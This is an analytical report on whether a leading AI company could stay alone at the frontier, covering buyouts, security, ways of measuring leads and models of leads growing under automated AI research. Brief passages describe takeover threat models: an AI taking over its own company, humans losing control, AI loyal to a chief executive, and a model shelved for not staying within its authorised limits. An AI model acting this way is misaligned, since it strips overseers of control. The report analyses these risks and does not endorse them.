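# Could one AI company's lead shut out its rivals? Buyouts, security and the role of government

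## The claim and what would have to be true

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. A handful of them compete closely, but some researchers and investors think one company could move so far ahead that no other would catch up. On this view, the company with the most capable systems (the leader) would use them to speed up its own research, buy any rivals it could not outpace, and protect its work well enough that theft or sabotage could not undo its lead.

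Anthropic has made the claim too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, quotes an old pitch deck in which the company told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Those models now exist, and no company dominates the market. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 13 percent of the business AI spending tracked by the expense platform Ramp, and Anthropic's Claude Fable took about 8 percent, according to *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (Khaleej Times, 2026). The forecast was about later cycles, so these figures neither support nor refute it.

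### What a frontier company makes, and what it spends

A company trains a model by processing huge amounts of text, code and images on specialised chips, adjusting billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well. Those numbers are the model weights. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a finished model is just a large file on a computer. Anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model. A company also has algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for building better or cheaper models, and an employee can leave with those in his head.

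Computing power, or compute, means the chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity they draw. It is Anthropic's biggest expense, and most of it goes towards developing the next model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27 percent of that went on running Claude for paying customers, while at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

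The spending has to continue because models become outdated quickly. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Khaleej Times put Anthropic's commitments to future computing at nearly $900 billion, though Yeni Şafak put the amount it must pay regardless of what happens at $417 billion or more.

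Two of the main American AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, are independent. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private and may list in 2027. The others are part of larger companies that have money from other businesses. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, SpaceXAI belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, and Meta runs its AI laboratory in-house. Chinese companies such as Moonshot also compete, often with open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by only about four months.

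A leading AI company that stayed independent could still depend on the rivals it hoped to outpace. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, and both companies, along with Microsoft, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Anthropic has also agreed to pay its rival SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms running into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

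Someone who bought every Anthropic share available on the open market would still lack a majority of the votes. Under the structure described in the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to go public, the seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the ordinary shareholder vote, and a separate trust generally elects a majority of the board.

### Why AI that improves AI matters

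Much of the work of improving an AI model is writing code, running experiments and reading the results. Automated AI research means AI systems doing this work in place of people. If it went far enough, it could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms and data at an accelerating pace without needing more chips. AI cannot yet do the whole job alone, but companies are planning for it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets "closing the loop", or getting AI to do the whole job, as Anthropic's core business plan. He notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

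The argument for a lasting lead depends on the difference between the calendar lead, which is how long a follower needs to reach the point where the leader stands today, and the capability gap, which is how much better the leader's systems are at a given moment. Ajeya Cotra writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, and that their products are fairly interchangeable. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, she argues, the same few months will mean a much larger difference in capability. Suppose the calendar lead is three months. If progress becomes ten times as fast for everyone, the follower is still three months behind, but the capability gap is equal to 30 months of progress at today's pace.

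Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead when AI matches human researchers would quickly build systems vastly more powerful than all its competitors'. She says this depends on takeoff speed, meaning how fast capabilities rise once AI reaches that level. It also depends on whether the leader sells access to its best models. Whitfill, in *Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, asks what happens if OpenAI uses each model to train the next and then sells access to the latest. A fast follower could use that model to train a better one while spending far less on research. The leader can try to forbid such use, or it can hoard, keeping its best models and discoveries inside the company. Kokotajlo (2019) bases his model of growing leads on hoarding in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*.

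### Three outcomes that people confuse

Market dominance is a commercial position in which a company has so large a share of sales, or so firm a hold on what others need, that it can set terms for customers and competitors. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the AI market is beginning to solidify and that delay could let large technology companies entrench their power. Two companies further up the supply chain are already dominant, though neither can give orders to governments. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites the "near monopoly" of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in advanced chips and the still tighter hold of the Dutch firm ASML on the extreme ultraviolet technology used to make them.

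A firm is alone at the frontier if no other company has systems of comparable capability. This technical lead need not bring market dominance. A leader that kept its best model to itself might sell little, while followers sold weaker, cheaper models to nearly everyone. A company with a model no better than its rivals' could also dominate sales through its cloud business or existing customers.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world, including its states. Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for the views of experts who expect the leader in AI to gain such an advantage. These experts expect automated research to make the lead in AI impossible to close. The leader would then use it to develop weapons and defences that neutralise its opponents, such as cyberattacks that disable a nuclear power's means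 of retaliation. Most of this literature is about a state gaining the advantage. A private company would have to gain it under a government that can tax it, regulate it or take it over. Cotra nevertheless calls it plausible that a company with sole access to a vast superintelligent workforce could develop weapons that threaten the US military.

Experts dispute both steps. One group in the survey agrees that progress will be fast but expects humans to lose control of such systems, in which case the company would have no advantage to use. Another expects AI to replace much human labour without letting any one actor prevail over all the rest.

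### Six conditions

A company's lead shuts out its rivals, in the sense of leaving it alone at the frontier, if the following hold:

1. **The lead is large.** The leader's systems are better by a margin that matters, and followers need more than a few weeks to match them.
2. **The lead lasts.** Followers do not close the gap through their own research, through hiring, or through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities.
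3. **The leader outpaces or buys each rival that matters.** A single well-funded company that keeps up and refuses to sell is enough to defeat the claim.
4. **The law allows it, or acts too late.** Authorities either approve the purchases or fail to stop them in time.
5. **Theft does not hand the lead away.** Nobody copies the weights or the algorithmic secrets and puts them to use.
6. **Sabotage does not stop the work.** Nobody damages the models, the data centres or the supply of chips badly enough to let others catch up.

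Merger law matters less if the leader outruns its rivals instead of buying them, since there is no merger to review. Theft matters in either case. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* argues that China has a motive both to steal and to sabotage American models, and that unreleased models that do AI research would be especially valuable targets. Besides hackers, AI companies may also face infiltrators. Anthropic told investors that people might seek jobs there under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. More capable attackers require stronger defences, and researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have defined five security levels on that principle, which AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes.

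All six conditions must also be met within the company's calendar lead. Negotiating a purchase, getting the authorities to approve it and securing a company against a hostile state all take time. A company that is nine months ahead but needs two years to do these things does not meet the conditions, however good its systems are.

### How the conditions combine

A claim that needs several things to be true at once is less likely than any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a company already has a large lead and that each of the other five conditions has a 70 percent chance of holding. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. If the company's having a large lead is also given a 70 percent chance, the result falls to about 12 percent. The condition about rivals must also hold for each rival. With four rivals and an independent 90 percent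 chance of dealing with each, the chance of dealing with all four is about 66 percent.

These conditions are linked, however, mainly because a larger lead helps to meet several of them. It gives the leader more time, makes rivals easier to outpace and may make their owners more willing to sell. It also brings in money. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which computing power makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more computing power. Better AI may also help to find and fix security weaknesses that a thief could exploit.

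To see how much this can matter, suppose the lead is equally likely to be vast or only comfortable. Each of the five conditions has a 90 percent chance of holding if the lead is vast and a 50 percent chance if it is comfortable. Each condition's overall chance is still 70 percent, as before, but the chance that all five hold is about 31 percent, the average of 59 percent with a vast lead and 3 percent with a comfortable one. Multiplying the five overall chances together would give only about 17 percent.

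A large lead can also make some of the other conditions less likely to hold. A company that is visibly about to win gives regulators a reason to hurry and foreign states a reason to attack. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) raises the same worry about a single national project, which might draw earlier and more serious attacks than several smaller ones. If such reactions were strong enough, the chance that all the conditions hold could fall below 17 percent. The size of the lead therefore deserves more scrutiny than any other condition, but a large lead does not guarantee that a company could shut out its rivals.

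### Why people care

A secure leader could slow down and make its systems safe, but it would also hold unchecked power. Companies in close competition find it hard to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the means to slow development if that becomes necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. The statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. Even so, Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

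*Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses this to argue for fewer competitors. It favors horizontal integration, in which companies doing the same job merge or cooperate, because a cautious leader with few or no rivals could take its time. It opposes vertical integration, in which one company controls successive stages of the supply chain. Its example is an industry with one company at each of five stages: making chips, writing operating systems, collecting data, training base models and fine-tuning them. Any of the five could become alarmed and slow the others down, because they would have no competitor to turn to. If one company owned all five stages, everything would depend on that company's caution. The essay notes that competition authorities usually take the opposite view and worry more about mergers between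 direct rivals than about mergers along the chain.

Events have not followed this design. Google makes its own AI chips, rents out data centres and trains frontier models, so a Google that absorbed its rivals would be integrated in both directions. The safety benefit may also be small. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, considers a leading company that spends a lead of two to nine months on making its AI safe. Even then, he expects the company to hand the work over to AI in a hurried and possibly "janky" way. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes a lead of one to twelve months and concedes that the available resources would not ensure a high degree of safety.

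The objection about power is harder to meet. Cotra warns that police and armed forces could come to rely wholly on one company's AI, and that this AI might be loyal to the company's chief executive. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* adds that automation could leave far fewer people inside a company with insight into what it is doing or a say in it. Keeping several companies level would spread the power, but Cotra accepts that a tighter race leaves each of them less room for safety work. She prefers to require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with a third party checking that they do both. The first rule would also weaken the leader's hold on the frontier, since a follower could buy the systems the leader was using to pull ahead.

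## How to measure the leader's lead

Outsiders judge which company leads in AI by test scores, the length of task a model can finish, computing power, revenue and how much of a company's own research its AI does. The useful figure is how many months ahead the leader is, which none of these measures gives directly.

### What each measure misses

Computing power is fairly easy to see from outside, since large data centres are hard to hide, but it is a loose guide to how good a model is. Epoch AI publishes rough estimates of the computation used to train models. Grok 4, from the company now called SpaceXAI, took about 7.6 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher on Epoch's capability index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after it, apparently with under a tenth of the computation. Epoch calls its figures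 for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but they would have to be very wrong for capability to closely follow computation.

Revenue depends on prices, sales staff and customers' habits as well as on the model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that two open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. A company can therefore earn far more than rivals whose models could do much of the same work.

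Prices may be more informative. In September 2026 OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens (small chunks of text) fed into GPT-6 Astra and $50 per million it produced, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks AI models. By late November it was charging $8 and $40 for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same prices Anthropic had set for Claude Fable 5.2 earlier that month. A company far ahead of its rivals would have little need to match their prices, though lower running costs may explain the cut.

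The share of a company's research that AI does is relevant to whether the lead will grow, but it is the hardest measure to check because the company decides what counts and does the counting. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first of its public models to reach that level, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Such a rating shows that a model has passed a threshold, but not by how much or whether a rival's model has passed it too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

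Task length is easier to interpret. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times how long skilled people need for a set of tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. As models improve, METR also needs longer tasks, which are slow to build.

Single benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of scored questions or tasks, become less useful in a similar way. Epoch AI finds that the best models tend to all score near the maximum within one to three years. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent in early 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later reached about 75 percent and Claude Fable 5 reached 88 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model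 had scored 98 percent. Even a much better model from a rival could now beat Astra by two points at most.

### The record since GPT-4

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round saturation by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch assumes that each model has a capability C and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

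A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Models far above it should all score close to 100, so only harder benchmarks can separate them. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known results, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It intends a ten-point gap to mean the same anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's task length.

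OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks.

Those figures are for models, so they include times when a company beat its own leading model. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts only 12 changes between companies over a longer period that starts with GPT-4. If both counts rest on the same scores, at least five of the 17 changes were within a single company. Companies have therefore held the lead for somewhat longer than seven weeks at a time.

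### Turning points into months

The best models have gained about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Dividing a gap in points by that rate gives a gap in time. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra stood at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, as Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic was

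(166 − 164) ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 1.7 months

Each point equals about 0.9 months, or 26 days. If Epoch revised either score by one point, the lead would become 0.9 or 2.6 months.

Epoch re-estimates every score when it adds new results, so a model's score can change without a new test. The change can be as large as Astra's lead. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, has 138.8 points in one Epoch table and 140.9 in another. The margins of error are also wide. Epoch's 90 percent interval for OpenAI's o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, a range equal to nearly three months of progress. When two models have been given the same tests, their errors can partly cancel, so a direct comparison is more reliable than their separate intervals suggest. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new method that allows such comparisons.

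A single overall score can also hide which company leads in each field. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but on software engineering it scored 164 against 167 for Fable 5.1. If software scores rise at the same 14 points a year, Anthropic was 2.6 months ahead in software engineering in the same month that OpenAI was 1.7 months ahead overall. Software engineering is arguably the better guide to a company's ability to automate its own research, since much of that research consists of writing code. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits capability into four scales, including one for reasoning about new problems and another for carrying out long tasks.

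Both companies have since released better models. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on the ECI, and the record has risen to 174, according to Globaia. That is eight points above Astra's September score, a gain that would take about seven months at the usual rate but took no more than a few. Progress may have sped up, or Epoch may have revised its scores, so it is safest to compare only scores that Epoch published together.

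The companies were close that month on the rival index from Artificial Analysis. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 took the lead with 65 points, overtaking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. After GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* found Fable ahead only at its maximum effort setting, which lets the model work longest on each task. One setting lower, the leading models tied at 62. The public scores of late 2026 do not reliably show that the leader had any advantage.

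### How far behind open-weight models are

Even a company that had bought or outrun every closed rival would face open-weight models. In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated from data since January that these models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months and eight ECI points. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and seven points.

At 14 points a year, however, eight points is nearly seven months. The two answers differ partly because the best closed models improve in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 until March, when a new one scores 158. An open model that reaches 151 in July counts as four months behind, because no closed model had reached 151 before March. But it is still seven points behind the leader, which is six months of progress at the usual rate. The four-month figure measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The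 calendar lead is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, so seven months is the better estimate of it if open models keep improving at the usual rate.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a real case from the Artificial Analysis index. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model 3.4 months older. Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

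The gap is similar or wider in cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind on its own cyber index in October 2026. These averages understate the gap on the hardest tasks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser and found that it beat other open models but was far behind the leading American models.

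Public tests probably make open models look better than they are. Epoch has some evidence that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to well-known benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and finds that the gap is almost twice as large on the private ones. It also cautions that some testers run open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly and make the gap look larger than it is. On this evidence, the lead over open models is between four and eight months.

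Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so this lag overlaps with China's lag behind the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025. The gap stayed between four and 14 months.

### How the test is run

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that feeds it information, stores its notes and lets it use tools. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can explore unfamiliar environments and work out how to solve them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored about 63 percent on it with the standard harness of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, and 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* calls both figures legitimate, as long as anyone who quotes one says how the test was run.

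The standard figure is better for comparing companies, because their models then work under the same conditions. The higher figure may be a better guide to what OpenAI can do with Astra internally, where it can use its best harness. But a harness is ordinary software, and a rival could probably copy the idea faster than it could train a better model, so a lead that comes mostly from the harness is unlikely to last.

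Changes to an index can have a similar effect. Astra scored 61.2 on one version of the Artificial Analysis index and came fourth, behind Fable 5.1 at 65.7 and two other Anthropic models. Within days, Artificial Analysis moved to a revised version, on which Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first at 53. By November, the same Astra model had 57 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

Cost complicates the comparison further. Artificial Analysis found that Astra matched Fable 5.1 at about 40 percent of the cost per task, so the same money would buy two and a half times as much work. That matters to a company that wants to run thousands of AI researchers at once. But what customers pay is only a rough guide to what the company itself spends. The choice of setting can also distort the comparison. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at a twentieth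 of the cost, but Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI made Fable look expensive by needlessly running it at maximum effort.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

Public scores cover the models that companies choose to release. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, although Epoch and METR tested it early, according to hugobowne's page *Epoch AI*. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that independent testers could not evaluate the later Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public either. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in late September. OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). OpenAI therefore had a newer model than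 any in the public rankings for at least seven weeks.

Restrictions also affect the scores of models on sale. Claude Fable refuses some requests related to biology or hacking, and testers can choose to pass these to an older Claude model. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Fable 5.1 scored 22.9 percent on SRE Bench with older models helping on 195 of 262 tasks, and 10.7 percent if those tasks count as failures. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, counting such tasks as failures lowers its score only from 85 to 79 percent. None of these scores measures what the model could do without the restrictions. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and approved organisations can apply to use the less restricted Mythos, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

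Holding models back hides a lead when the leader does it and exaggerates one when the follower does. If each company waits a certain time between finishing a model and releasing it, then

real lead = public lead + leader's delay − follower's delay

The public lead in September was 1.7 months. If OpenAI held its models for three months before release and Anthropic held its models for one, OpenAI's real lead would be 3.7 months. If the delays were the other way round, OpenAI would be 0.3 months behind. When companies are this close, a two-month difference in release delays can reverse their order.

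The gap between a company's internal and public models could become much larger if it began hoarding its best models. Outsiders might then see an ordinary lead, or none, while the company used a far better model for its own research.

### What to check

A company can test its own unreleased models. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, which uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. But the leader cannot see its rivals' unreleased models, so it too can only estimate its lead.

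| To find out | An outsider can observe | Only the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| How good its best model is | Scores of released models on the same index version, harness and effort setting | Scores of unreleased models, and of released ones without safeguards |
| How long it holds models back | Release dates, announced delays, limits on access | When training finished and when staff began using the model |
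| How long its AI can work alone | Results from METR and other outside testers | How often long internal projects succeed without help |
| How much computing power goes into research | Data centres, chip orders, spending in public filings | The division between experiments, training and customers |
| Whether customers see a difference | Prices, published revenue, market share | Which customers are about to leave, and why |
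| How much research its AI does | Published ratings and percentages, where the company gives them | How much sooner the next model will be ready as a result |
| How close the followers are | Rivals' released models, and open-weight models that anyone can test | What each follower has not released, which only that follower knows |

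## How to project whether the lead grows or shrinks

In September 2026 OpenAI led Anthropic by less than two months, which is too little to shut anyone out. People who expect one company to end up alone at the frontier think its lead will grow once AI does most AI research. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine" in which any gap between the leader and the rest can then only widen. Whether that is right depends on how one measures the lead. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who made a similar argument in 2019, later realised he had confused two ways of measuring it.

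### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Kokotajlo accepted this and concluded that one AI project could dominate, whereas many people had concluded that nobody would, because many companies and countries would share in the progress. He argued that a country 30 years ahead of all the others in the industrial era could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as 30 years was then, and technology projects sometimes have leads that long. He put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more.

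Critics objected that such a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a toy model in which each project chooses whether to publish or hoard its discoveries. It can use everything that anyone has published, plus its own hoard. Suppose there are 900 published ideas, the leader has hoarded 100 and its closest rival has hoarded 10. The leader can use 1,000 ideas and the rival 910, even though outsiders made most of the discoveries. If having more ideas also makes research faster, the leader adds to its hoard faster than the rival does, so the difference grows.

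Kokotajlo withdrew this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had treated the leader's growing advantage in ideas as if it were an advantage in time. In the example above, the leader is 90 ideas ahead, so a rival that gains 30 ideas a year needs three years to reach the leader's present position. If research becomes ten times as fast for everyone, the rival gains 300 ideas a year and needs less than four months. The leader would then need to be 900 ideas ahead to keep a three-year lead.

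Kokotajlo compares two AI projects to identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway. If one car enters the ramp three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car is always three seconds behind. This corresponds to every project keeping all its ideas to itself. If the leader instead gets 90 percent of its new ideas from public research, most of its acceleration comes from a source that also helps its rival, like a wind pushing both cars equally. The distance between them then grows only slightly, and the time between them shrinks sharply. He concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a period of acceleration would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

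He still thought a single company could gain a decisive lead, and that doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. He also accepted that the power to dominate might depend on how far ahead a company is in ideas, not in time. If so, a company could dominate a rival that was only slightly behind it in time.

### Could a company do this, or only a state?

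Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. A company needs chips, energy and other firms' technology, and it pays for them by selling its own technology. One that hoards its discoveries earns less, so it should fall behind rivals that sell theirs. A company with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending, and Christiano thought it would then be more like a coalition of states than a business.

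Kokotajlo had two answers. First, investors or a parent company could support a hoarding company for several years, as Google's parent did with DeepMind, which was then losing about a billion dollars a year. Second, a company would not need to defeat a state in war. He imagined it taking over the US government through AI-enhanced lobbying and activism, perhaps with some underhand methods. But he usually also imagined that the company's own AI had already taken over the company, so neither its owners nor its managers would have won anything.

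The first answer is weaker than it was in 2019, because frontier companies now spend far more on computing. Few investors could cover Anthropic's bills for years while it kept its best products off the market. A few months would be more affordable, so it matters a great deal how long the leader would have to hold back its best products.

### A three-month lead at ten times the speed

Suppose the leader is three months ahead when automated AI research makes its progress ten times as fast. Its capability gap, measured in months of progress at the old pace, depends on how long it has the speed-up to itself:

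gap = lead + (speed-up − 1) × months of exclusive speed-up

In each month when only the leader has the tenfold speedup, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in ten months, while the follower makes one month's worth, so the gap grows by nine months of old-pace progress. Once both companies are running at ten times the old pace, the gap stops growing, and the lead in calendar time is the gap divided by ten.

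In Cotra's argument on Planned Obsolescence, the follower speeds up when it reaches the point where the leader did. That takes three months, during which the gap grows to 3 + 9 × 3 = 30 months of progress at the old pace, though the follower is still three months behind on the calendar. If progress continued to accelerate beyond ten times the old pace, the gap would keep growing while the calendar lead stayed at three months. So the claim that the gap can only widen may be correct even though the follower never falls further behind in time.

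The outcome is very different if both companies speed up at once, which could happen if the discovery that made research so fast became public or if both used the same AI for research. The leader's secret ideas are still worth three months of work at the old pace, but the follower can now do that work in 0.3 months, or about nine days.

The leader does best if the follower can't speed up even after it has good enough AI. For example, the follower might lack chips, or a government might restrict its research. If the follower is held back until six months after the leader speeds up, the gap reaches 3 + 9 × 6 = 57 months. At the old pace, the follower would need almost five years to close it.

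| When the follower speeds up | Capability gap, in months of old-pace progress | Calendar lead once both are ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the leader | 3 | 9 days |
| Three months later, on reaching the same point | 30 | 3 months |
| Six months later | 57 | 5.7 months |

The leader must finish anything that depends on being the only company with a given capability within its calendar lead. Suppose it is the first to build AI that can automate research, and it then spends a year in talks to buy a rival. If the rival builds such AI three months into the talks, it will have had nine months of fast progress by the time they end, and its systems will be far better than the leader's were at the start. The leader's will be better still, which may help where relative strength decides the result, such as in attacking and defending computer networks. But the leader cannot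 assume that the rival is still as weak as it was when the talks began.

Each month the leader pauses out of caution also shortens its calendar lead by a month, whatever the speed of progress. In Cotra's case, a one-month pause after the speed-up would reduce the lead from three months to two, and the gap from 30 months to 20. Anthropic has warned that a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who leads, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

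### Hoarding or selling

A leader that sells access to its best model may give up its exclusive speed-up. If Whitfill's fast follower can rent the latest model and use it to build the next one, the leader never gains its 30-month lead, and the follower might even overtake the leader.

Delaying a model's release can greatly widen the lead. Suppose the leader uses its new model privately for one month and then sells it to everyone. With a three-month lead and a tenfold speed-up, the gap grows to 12 months. Once the follower can use the model too, it needs about five weeks to reach the position the leader held at release. A month is well within the normal variation in release dates, so a company could hold a model back that long without making it obvious.

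The leader also has options between keeping its AI to itself and selling it openly. It could use its best general model internally and sell a weaker one, or sell AI that does a narrow range of jobs well but cannot do research. It could forbid customers to build competing models, though it would have to detect those who did. It could also limit how much each customer uses, which might work because automated research needs a lot of AI labour. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A follower renting a similar workforce from the leader would be easy to notice and would have to pay the leader's prices. It would need less access to copy a model through distillation, and could steal one without being a customer.

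Cotra's proposal to require companies to sell any model they use internally would work for the same reason. If the law required immediate sale at a reasonable price and without limits on volume, both companies would speed up at nearly the same time. The follower would be about nine days behind instead of three months, provided it had enough money and could use the model as productively as the leader did. The law would be much less effective if it allowed a delay of even a month or two.

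Hoarding models for a long time would put most of Anthropic's income at risk, because customers move quickly to newer models. But a company would lose little by withholding a model for the three months in which its lead is worth the most. Christiano's objection therefore applies mainly to a leader that needs years to secure its position. If a few months are enough, the leader may be able to withhold its model first and sell it afterwards.

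### How much faster could research become?

The tenfold speed-up is only an illustration. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the chip supply stayed fixed. Better software would provide more and better AI researchers, which would improve the software again. But each improvement would be harder to find than the last. A software intelligence explosion occurs if the first effect outweighs the second, and they think the evidence suggests that it would.

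Davidson and Thomas Houlden quantify this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times as much research labour but no more computing power. They run many simulations of what happens next, each time drawing the important quantities at random from ranges they consider plausible.

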